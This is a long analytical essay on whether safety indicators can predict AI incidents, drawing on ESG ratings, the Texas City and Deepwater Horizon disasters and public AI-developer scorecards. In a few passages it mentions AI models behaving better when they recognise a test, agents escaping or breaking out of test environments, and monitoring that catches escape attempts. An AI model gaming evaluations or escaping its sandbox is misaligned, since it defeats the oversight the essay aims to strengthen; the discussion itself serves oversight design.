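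Another problem is that researchers rarely know how long an effect should take. Chen and colleagues weren't sure when employee satisfaction would affect results at IJK, so they tested five dimensions of it against revenue and profit in the same year and in the next. One of the 20 relationships was significant, which is what chance alone would produce on average at the usual 5% level. Anyone who tests a dozen AI safety indicators over several time lags will almost certainly find something that appears to work, so they should choose the indicator and the lag before looking at the incidents.

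Poor measurement can hide a real relationship. Wharton Magazine describes a financial services firm whose own surveys showed 80% of customers satisfied in one quarter and 55% in the next. Christopher Ittner, who studied the firm, concluded that its measure contained too much error. Suppose an indicator's true correlation with later incidents is 0.7, but half the variation in its published figures is random noise. The observed correlation will then be about 0.7 × √0.5, or 0.49. With nine AI developers, a correlation of 0.7 would just be statistically significant, but one of 0.49 would not.

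Measurement this poor appears to be common. *Coming Up Short on Nonfinancial Performance Measurement* (Ittner and Larcker, 2003) drew on a study of more than 60 companies and a survey of 297 senior executives. According to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, 70% of the companies used metrics that lacked statistical validity and reliability. A valid metric measures what it is supposed to, and a reliable one registers real changes without adding errors of its own. One home finance company had nearly 300 measures on its executive dashboard. Another company aimed for 100% customer satisfaction, then discovered that completely satisfied customers spent no more than those who were 80% satisfied.

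Only 23% of the companies had built a model of how their non-financial measures led to financial results and then checked it. Their return on assets was on average 2.95% higher than that of companies without such models, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to check their models. A second paper from the same year, *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003), however, found that these models were associated with greater satisfaction with the measurement system but had almost no association with economic performance.

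Harvard Business Review's *The True Measures of Success* (2012) argues that two financial measures, sales growth and earnings-per-share growth, are only loosely connected to creating value, as are customer loyalty and product quality.

### Comparing a company's claims with its physical capacity

Non-financial figures can also help an outsider judge whether a company is telling the truth. In 2009, Joseph Brazel, Keith Jones and Mark Zimbelman tested this on companies that had committed accounting fraud. They compared each company's revenue growth with the growth of its physical capacity, because the shops, factories and employees needed to make sales are much harder to fake than the sales themselves. The gap was significantly larger at the fraudulent companies than at honest competitors, and it helped to predict fraud even after the researchers accounted for known warning signs.

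A large gap justifies an investigation but doesn't prove fraud, since a company may have become more productive or started outsourcing. Fraud is also rare, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose that 2% of companies commit fraud, and a test flags 60% of those companies and 20% of honest ones. Among 1,000 companies, it will flag 12 fraudulent ones and 196 honest ones, so about 94% of the alarms will be false.

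AI developers make claims that an outsider could check in the same way. A developer might say, for example, that its engineers review all the code its AI agents write. If the agents' output grows tenfold in a year and the hours spent on review grow by 20%, each line gets about an eighth of the review time it used to. Perhaps the engineers have better tools, or other AI systems now do most of the reviewing, but the developer should have to explain which. The check needs only two figures that should grow together, so it can be done without knowing how review time relates to incidents. It works best if different people collect the two figures, because a developer that controls both can adjust them to match.

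### Ratings of environmental and social conduct

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings are the closest commercial equivalent to a general grade for an AI developer's safety. Rating agencies sell investors a score for how a company treats the environment, its workers and others, and how well its board oversees it. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ratings from six major agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings of the same companies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies have correlations above 0.9.

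Berg and his co-authors then sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories to find the sources of the disagreement. Differences in *measurement*, where agencies assess the same thing with different indicators, accounted for 56% of it. For instance, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers. Differences in *scope*, where one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying, accounted for 38%. Differences in *weights*, where agencies agree on the facts but not on their importance, accounted for only 6%.

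The agencies disagree mainly about how good a company's labour practices are, rather than how much labour practices matter. Letting each investor choose the weights, a popular remedy for disagreement over values, would therefore solve very little. The researchers also found that an agency with a high opinion of a company overall tended to score it well in individual categories, so a rating with 50 categories may contain far fewer than 50 independent judgements.

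Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in 2022 that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more information. Analysts have more to interpret when a company discloses more, and they can reach different conclusions if they have no agreed way to interpret it. AI scorecards could disagree for the same reason.

Averaging ratings from several agencies reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If every rating were the truth plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.54 between agencies would imply that a single rating has a correlation of about 0.73 with the truth, and an average of six ratings one of about 0.94. But agencies share some errors because they rely on many of the same company reports. In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices ranked Volkswagen first among carmakers. The same month, the US Environmental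 Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. AI models that behave better when they recognise a test could similarly mislead every rater at once.

Researchers have tested whether such ratings predict later misconduct, with modest results. In 2009, Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel examined the environmental ratings of KLD, an American agency that listed "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. Companies with more concerns went on to produce slightly more pollution and break more environmental rules, but strengths predicted neither. Concerns included regulatory penalties and heavy emissions, while strengths included pollution-prevention programmes, so past bad conduct was a better guide than the measures a company had taken to improve. George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon later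 found that the average of several agencies' ratings predicted ESG news about a company, but less well when the agencies disagreed.

### What carries over to AI developers

These researchers had far more data than anyone has on AI developers. In the earlier example, developers with a completed outside review had an 8.75% yearly risk of a serious incident, and those without one had an 18.1% risk. A researcher would need about 450 company-years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that much data from nine developers would take 50 years, and the review would have to mean the same thing throughout.

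Banker and colleagues got around this shortage by studying individual hotels instead of hotel companies. They had almost 1,300 monthly observations from 18 hotels, all run by one operator. A developer with 40 teams could record how much staged sabotage each team's monitoring catches, then count the unauthorised actions that team's agents take per hour of activity over the following months. It would need to find those actions without relying on the team's monitoring, for example through later forensic checks or complaints from outsiders, so that better monitoring didn't inflate a team's count. Such a study could show managers where to direct their attention, but not whether one developer is safer than another, since a measure that works inside one company may fail in the next, as customer satisfaction did.

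Outsiders also need to see the same figures repeatedly. *Analysts' use of nonfinancial information disclosures* found that financial analysts misjudged wireless companies' non-financial metrics mainly when the companies disclosed them irregularly, and found no evidence of such mistakes when companies disclosed them persistently. If an AI developer changes its safety tests with every model, readers can't compare the results across models. The homebuilding surveys suggest collecting these figures at fixed intervals after each release, because an annual survey would mix models that customers have used for a week with models they have used for 11 months.

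Most of these studies tested whether indicators predict profit. Customer satisfaction affects profit because an unhappy hotel guest can stay elsewhere next time. The victims of an AI incident may not be the developer's customers, so even the strongest results on customer satisfaction are no reason to expect safety indicators to predict a developer's earnings. The studies of fraud and pollution are more relevant because they predicted misconduct. They suggest that an outsider with limited time should first check for past breaches and inconsistent figures, and give little weight to programmes a developer advertises. But neither study covered accidents, let alone rare and very large ones.

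## What safety indicators predicted in hazardous industries

Oil refineries, drilling rigs and building sites have kept safety statistics for decades, so after a disaster investigators can check what the statistics looked like beforehand. The best-documented case is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people on 23 March 2005. Eight months earlier, its managers had reported the refinery's lowest injury rate ever.

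### The best injury rate at Texas City

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any, while faulty instruments failed to show the rising level. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and formed a vapour cloud that an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The dead were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment.

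The refinery's managers had been counting *recordable injuries*, roughly those that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work. In July 2004 they presented the record low rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. Three people died at the site that year, but BP still raised its bonuses. Senior executives considered intervening further but decided against it because injury rates had improved. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

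BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe. It distinguished *personal safety*, which concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker, from *process safety*, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. Handrails and seat belts prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing. Explosions are also so rare that they add nothing to the injury count in a normal year.

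After three incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had already warned the company that injury rates were an unreliable guide to the risk of a major accident. OSHA, the US workplace regulator, also relied on injury rates. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, OSHA's focus on sites with high injury rates drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations of the most serious kind and fined BP $21 million.

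### What the other figures showed

BP had other figures that bore more directly on explosions. The table takes them from the two investigations.

| Indicator at Texas City | Before the explosion | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004 | Safer |
| Leaks of process materials | 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003, 607 in 2004 | More dangerous |
| Completion rate for process safety actions | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | More dangerous |
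| Time that equipment was available for use | Worse each year from 2002 to 2004; last of 29 Gulf Coast refineries in 2004 | More dangerous |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 in 2002, 1,641 in 2003, 1,788 in 2004 | Slightly safer |

Leaks are an especially good indicator because every explosion of this kind starts with one. Overdue inspections would have misled an outsider, even though the Baker panel treats them as a leading indicator, partly because BP's refineries counted them differently. Some counted whole piping systems, while others counted each of the hundreds or thousands of points where inspectors measure a pipe's thickness. BP gave the panel inconsistent figures for its Whiting refinery on three occasions. Its Cherry Point refinery reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found faults in how the site scheduled and tracked inspections.

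The refinery's process safety manager believed that the completion rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. If so, this was the reverse of Goodhart's law, because people did less of the work once BP stopped rewarding the measure. But restoring the bonus might have improved only the paperwork. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff had ticked off steps in the start-up procedure without completing them, and had signed off on the position of the trailers without seriously analyzing the hazard.

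Near misses were a poor guide because so few people reported them. The same vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three of these appeared in no BP database, and only two led to a safety investigation. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the instrument that measured it. Operators hadn't reported this, and managers hadn't looked for it in the computer records. AI developers could avoid the same mistake by counting unauthorised actions in their agents' logs instead of relying on engineers to report them.

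The clearest warnings came from staff. Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 in late 2004, and reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers also thought their managers focused too much on seat belts. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion predicted that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Outsiders saw none of this, and even the safety reports BP's directors received omitted three major accidents at the site.

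A fair test of warning signs must include sites that didn't explode, because warnings are easy to find after a disaster. BP's refinery at Toledo, Ohio, much smaller than the one at Texas City, had 99 leaks in 2005. That was more than five times as many as any of BP's three other refineries outside Texas City, and the count had been rising since 2003. No disaster on the scale of Texas City followed. A fire did kill two workers at Toledo in 2022, but that was 17 years later, far outside the term of a one-year insurance policy. Leaks can therefore be a good reason to inspect a refinery even if they are a weak predictor of an explosion in the next year.

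### Safety bonuses after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Managers from BP, which was leasing the rig, and Transocean, which owned it, were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

A year later, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history". *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) pointed out that the statistics behind this claim left out the 11 deaths, nine of them among Transocean's own workers. Safety determined a quarter of executives' cash bonuses (*Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths*, Claims Journal, 2011), and executives received two-thirds of that part (*Transocean Execs Land Fat Safety Bonuses*, Davis Doig,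 2011). The year before, the company had withheld all executive bonuses after four deaths, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the National Wildlife Federation's *Gulf Spill Rig Owner*.

Including the deaths would hardly have changed the injury rate. Companies calculate it as

recordable injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The rate counts injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year, so a rate of 1.0 means about one injury per hundred workers. If a company's staff work 40 million hours in a year, 11 deaths add only 0.055 to the rate, and the rate would still fall if there were a few dozen fewer cut fingers than the year before.

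Transocean also used a second measure, of potential severity. In correspondence with Transocean, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked how it calculated both rates, how 2010 compared with earlier years, and how the severity rate for the Deepwater Horizon compared with those for the company's other rigs. In a later letter, they objected that the filing still left out past figures for injuries, severity and deaths that Transocean had already given them. The company restated its account of executive pay in an amended annual report (*Form 10-K/A*). Anyone reading a safety score from an AI developer would need the same context: the formula, past results and the results for separate parts of the company.

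### One injury in 200,000 hours

Even where ordinary injuries are what a reader cares about, the rate is much less precise than it looks. Suppose a company has one recordable injury in 200,000 hours, giving a rate of 1.0. If injuries strike independently at a constant underlying rate λ, the number in this period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the λ at which one injury or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

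e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.6

The lower end is the λ at which one injury or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.03

So the company's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, a range of more than two hundredfold.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, use a simpler approximation that gives an interval of 0.18 to 5.66. (TRIR stands for total recordable incident rate.) They call the two methods practically indistinguishable, but with a single injury the lower limits differ about sevenfold. More usefully, they compare two invented companies, one with seven injuries in 980,000 hours (a rate of 1.4) and the other with 24 in six million hours (a rate of 0.8). The difference could easily be luck, even though the first rate is almost twice the second, because the intervals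 (0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19) overlap. To state a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people.

Hallowell and colleagues then analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate was random, and that a company needs at least 100 months of data before its past rate predicts its future rate reasonably well. They also found no discernible association between the rate and deaths, which contradicts a belief that many safety managers took from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man who argued that minor and serious accidents occur in fixed ratios and have the same causes.

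The study's data deserve some caution. It reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, which over 15 years would take about 109 million full-time employees. If the figure should be billion, the companies employed about 109,000 people, which is plausible. At roughly ten deaths a year per 100,000 workers, a typical figure for American construction, that would mean about 160 deaths across 1,800 company-months. Most months would have none, so the study could have missed a real but moderate link between injuries and deaths. It is a good reason not to take a low injury rate as evidence that deaths are unlikely, but it doesn't prove that injuries and deaths are unrelated.

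ESG data providers still give investors mostly incident counts. Shift (2025), a non-profit that works on business and human rights, reviewed the workplace safety indicators these providers use. More than half counted recordable incidents, about 15% covered policies and practices, and 5% covered how companies govern safety.

### Fifteen years without a catastrophe

For AI catastrophes, the count so far is zero. Five clean years at one developer rule out only a rate above 0.6 a year, and pooling the records of several developers still leaves a high limit. After n developer-years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is

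ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. Watching five developers for three years each gives 15 developer-years, so the limit is about 20% a year, although the actual risk may be far lower. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 developer-years, or about 33 years with nine developers.

Pooling developers also assumes that they are equally dangerous. If four are very careful and one is reckless, the pooled record makes the reckless one look safer than it is. The reckless developer's own three-year record can rule out only an average of more than one catastrophe a year.

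Counting lesser incidents helps a little. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models, if they were independent, would be compatible with an average of 1.1 to 10.2 over a similar period. But at least some of them shared a cause, badly configured test environments, so the true uncertainty is greater. Texas City's 607 leaks give a range of only about 560 to 660, and chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 399. Deaths from explosions are too rare to be a useful indicator, and cut fingers have different causes from explosions, so a useful indicator has to count frequent events that share causes with the disaster.

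An AI developer could easily choose an indicator that, like a count of cut fingers, tracks minor harms but not the risk of a major accident. For example, offensive or harmful chatbot answers are common enough to measure precisely, and a developer could halve them by training its models to refuse more requests. This would not reduce the risk from a test environment that someone has accidentally connected to the internet.

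### Four tiers of failure

The Baker panel called for a common set of process safety indicators for refineries and chemical plants. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, published one as Recommended Practice 754. It sorts events into four tiers, from major releases of material down to lapses in routine safety work. The last column of the table lists possible equivalents at an AI developer.

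| Tier | At a refinery | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation or a costly fire, or one above a set quantity | An AI agent breaks into another company's systems and does serious damage |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences or a smaller quantity | An agent escapes its test environment and does little damage |
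| 3 | A process exceeds its safe limits, or an emergency system has to act | Monitoring blocks an agent's attempt to escape |
| 4 | A lapse in routine safety work, such as late training or an unfinished repair | Engineers skip a scheduled check of the test environment |

Companies can compare their results in the top two tiers because everyone uses the same definitions. The lower tiers are mainly for internal use, and each site chooses measures that suit its own equipment. Outsiders therefore see the releases but few of the earlier failures that might have warned of them.

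The four tiers are based on the assumption that reducing failures at the bottom will prevent disasters at the top. There is little public evidence for this, partly because companies don't publish comparable figures for the lower tiers. At Texas City, leaks and unfinished safety work supported the assumption and overdue inspections didn't, but that is only one refinery. Even with complete data, a test would take a long time. For example, 100 refineries might together have one deadly explosion a year, with the half that scores worse on a tier 4 indicator at twice the risk of the other half. Over ten years, the most likely result would be seven explosions in the worse half and three in the other. An indicator with no predictive value would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

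Tiers 1 and 2 should be easier to link, because both count releases and differ mainly in size and consequences. But a statistical link between them would be partly automatic, since a plant with more leaks has more chances of a large one. It also wouldn't show that late repairs or missed training predict releases in either tier. Twenty years after the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board listed the development and tracking of safety indicators among the industry's advances, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. Widespread use of indicators is some progress, but it isn't evidence that they predict accidents.

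Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written about several industrial disasters, questioned whether companies should sort indicators into leading and lagging. In a 2009 article he compared the Baker panel's report with HSE's guidance and found that neither used the terms in a way that settled whether a given indicator was leading or lagging. For example, the Baker panel counts the failure of a safety alarm as lagging because the alarm has already failed, but the failure comes before any explosion that the alarm should have prevented. Hopkins thought it more important to measure how well a company's controls against major hazards are working, and to count events that happen often enough to give a meaningful rate.

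CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR* lists replacements for the injury rate proposed by Hallowell's research group, including the *high-energy control assessment*. Observers on a building site look for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a suspended load or a deep trench, and record what share of them have a safeguard that still works when somebody makes a mistake. Each visit yields many observations, so nobody has to wait for an accident. An examiner could assess an AI developer similarly, by listing the most damaging actions its agents could take and counting how many a separate control would block if the model tried to take them. The examiner would still have to show that developers with higher scores have fewer serious incidents.

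### A British index for investors

The British government tried to give investors such information. Its Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sponsored the Corporate Health and Safety Performance Index, a free online tool for organisations with at least 250 employees. Fidderman explains in *CHaSPI* that HSE hoped directors would take health and safety more seriously if investors could assess it at their companies. According to HSE's *The development of a health and safety management index*, the consultancy Greenstreet Berman tested a first version with more than 20 organisations. The index opened in July 2005, four months after the Texas City refinery explosion.

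The index combined questions about how an organisation managed health and safety with results such as injuries and sickness absence. In that respect it was better than an injury rate alone. But participation was voluntary and organisations supplied their own answers, so a careless company could decline to take part or overstate its performance.

More than 640 companies were using the index by the time of a review in 2008 and 2009, according to SHP's *How is CHaSPI performing?*. Britain had roughly 6,000 private companies of the required size, so at most about one in ten took part. Investors could infer little from a company's absence, since most absent companies probably had an innocent reason, such as never having heard of the index.

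HSE's *Review of CHaSPI* also found that companies used the index mainly to compare themselves with others and to identify their own strengths and weaknesses. Opinions about its future were sharply divided. Investors' interest had been doubtful from the start. In an article reproduced in Labour and Capital's *'elf n safety* (2007), the pension fund trustee Jim Osborne called the index potentially very valuable, but admitted that many of his fellow trustees were unconvinced by the idea of corporate responsibility.

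The index did not last. The most likely explanation is that no investor needed it to make a decision, so companies gained little from a good score and could stay out without losing anything. American nuclear operators, by contrast, pay insurance premiums that depend partly on their plants' safety ratings.

PIRC, a firm that advises shareholders, compared the annual reports of Britain's largest listed companies with HSE's data and found that the companies routinely under-reported injuries and deaths to investors (Jessop, 2022, *UK companies under-reporting workplace injuries to investors*). British employers must report deaths and serious injuries to HSE, so PIRC could check the annual reports against figures that the companies had not prepared for shareholders.

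## Public scorecards of AI developers

Several non-profit and academic groups grade AI developers, mostly from public documents and with or without the developers' help. This makes the grades harder to avoid than the British index, which companies could stay out of by not filling in the questionnaire. The grades are free and easy to quote, so an investor with an afternoon to assess a developer's safety will probably start with one of them.

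### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute kept 35 of them from the Winter 2025 edition so that readers could compare the two editions.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities; outside testing before release |
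| Current harms | 9 | Results on four public safety benchmarks; reported incidents; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company says it identifies, measures, treats and governs risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting; answers to the institute's survey; positions on regulation |

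The institute then chooses the companies, looking for high positions on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and continued investment in new models. It also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. For each company, staff collect documents, news reports and benchmark results, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026 for this edition. They also send out a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

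Seven outside experts in AI research and policy read this evidence. Each expert grades only some of the domains, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute averages the experts' grades to get a score for each domain. For example, if three experts gave a company B, C+ and D for risk assessment, its score there would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 1.0)/3 = 2.1, or a C. The institute then averages the six domain scores equally to get an overall score, so the four indicators for existential safety together count as much as the ten for information sharing.

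The table compares the results with those in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Summer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C |
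| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | – | F |

Letter grades exaggerate some of these changes. OpenAI went from C+ to C after losing 0.03 points, because a C+ starts at 2.3. Rankings can also mislead. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh and DeepSeek only from seventh to eighth, although DeepSeek lost slightly more points. In the winter edition, xAI in fourth place had been only 0.07 points ahead of Meta in sixth.

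The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, the distance from C to B−. If their errors were independent, an overall score would have a standard error of 0.7/√24, or about 0.14. Two companies' scores would then need to differ by about 0.4 points before a reader could rule out chance. Google DeepMind leads Meta by well over that amount, but Anthropic leads OpenAI by slightly less.

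xAI's fall came mainly from disclosure and governance. Its grade for information sharing went from C to D and its grade for governance from D to F. It didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and returning the survey is itself an indicator. Reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. But xAI already had an F for current harms in the winter edition, so those reports could hardly lower its score. A reader who saw only the overall result might well assume that the images explained the fall.

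Some of the facts behind the grades are more useful than the grades. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An insurer could ask every developer how many days its staff use a new model before external testing is complete, and compare the answers.

### SaferAI's grades for promises

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in October 2024, used all kinds of public documents, but it had dropped the others by July 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its December 2025 study, explains that a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a system card may record something the company did once. Large companies also publish more, and SaferAI didn't want to reward them for volume. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in the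 first ratings, but the change of method makes it hard to say whether their risk management had become worse.

The study's 65 criteria adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Each criterion gets one of seven marks, from 0% if the framework doesn't mention it to 100% if the framework is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower mark than a commitment such as "we will". The criteria have different weights, but their four groups count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic's marks for the four groups were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average 34%.

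OpenAI came second with 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), and Microsoft and Amazon (18% each). xAI and NVIDIA scored 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI discloses that it had helped write G42's framework. It published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 marks, so readers can check its judgement.

A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. SaferAI takes this as a sign that developers could already do much better. But a careless developer could also go from the median score to the highest by copying its rivals' wording.

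The table leaves out companies with no framework. Mistral and Z.ai have no score because they were among six companies that promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit but hadn't published one, while Cohere, which kept that promise, came last. The AI Safety Index handles this better by giving companies without a framework a D− or an F.

The percentages mean little outside their own scale. In an earlier scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge checked companies against 42 recommended policies, and the best company met 82% of them. SaferAI's scale is much stricter, so a score of 34% on it doesn't show that developers have become worse since then.

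### Grades for disclosure and for kept promises

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades how much companies disclose about their most important models. Its 100 indicators include the sources of training data, the water a training run uses, and whistleblower protection. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, using an AI agent to find material they had missed. Companies could also clarify their practices during the process.

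Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but companies hadn't necessarily become that much more secretive, because Wan and colleagues had replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports had also fallen, from 74% to 30%. The researchers found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into it.

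Figures on water use are of little help to an insurer worried about break-ins by AI agents, but some indicators help show how reliable other safety evidence is. For example, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much leaked questions raised the scores.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may have scored higher because business customers ask more questions before signing a contract. Five of the largest developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. If so, a scorecard may lead the lowest scorers to disclose a little more without giving any developer a reason to be more transparent than the rest.

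A fourth scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), covers the eight voluntary commitments about testing, security and public trust that 15 companies made in 2023. It scores each company on what it has publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Most companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They may well guard those files carefully, but undisclosed precautions earn no points. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could say that its current products were outside the agreement.

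### Why the rankings agree

Five developers appear in the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's study and the Transparency Index. The table ranks these five only against each other.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 |
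| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The AI Safety Index has a rank correlation of 0.9 with each of the other two scorecards, and the correlation between those two is 0.7. The three scorecards agree more closely than ESG rating agencies usually do, but with only five companies, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

The agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy because these graders, like the ESG agencies, share sources and so can share errors. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the Institute's own reviewers chose the grades. For existential safety, the Institute used a list of research compiled by AI Lab Watch, another scorecard. All the graders also read many of the same company documents.

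The current harms domain offers a partial check, because outside groups created the benchmarks and the companies don't control the news reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still lead there, which suggests that their lead doesn't come only from good documentation. The order changes lower down, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have an F for risk assessment but a C− for current harms, ahead of Meta's D−. However, these benchmarks mostly test a model's answers, not its conduct as an agent, and one reviewer said that passing them amounts to "basic functionality".

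Scorecards usually disagree because they count different things. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind's contains more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, which covers much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's comparison is the better one for an investor who wants to know which company makes firmer promises, but not for one who wants to know which does more safety research.

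### What public documents leave out

Scorecards mostly measure promises and disclosures. SaferAI acknowledges that they can therefore underrate a developer with strong internal practices but little documentation, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without a system card. SaferAI also scores whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary skills.

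The Future of Life Institute can't independently verify individual claims either, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much a company spends on protecting model weights, because companies rarely publish this. Its survey covers some internal practices, but the companies write the answers themselves.

A grade can also remain in place after a developer weakens or drops the commitments it was based on. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 individual commitments. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the important changes, the developer's own account of the revision either omitted the change or described it too vaguely to show what had happened. The figure was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones.

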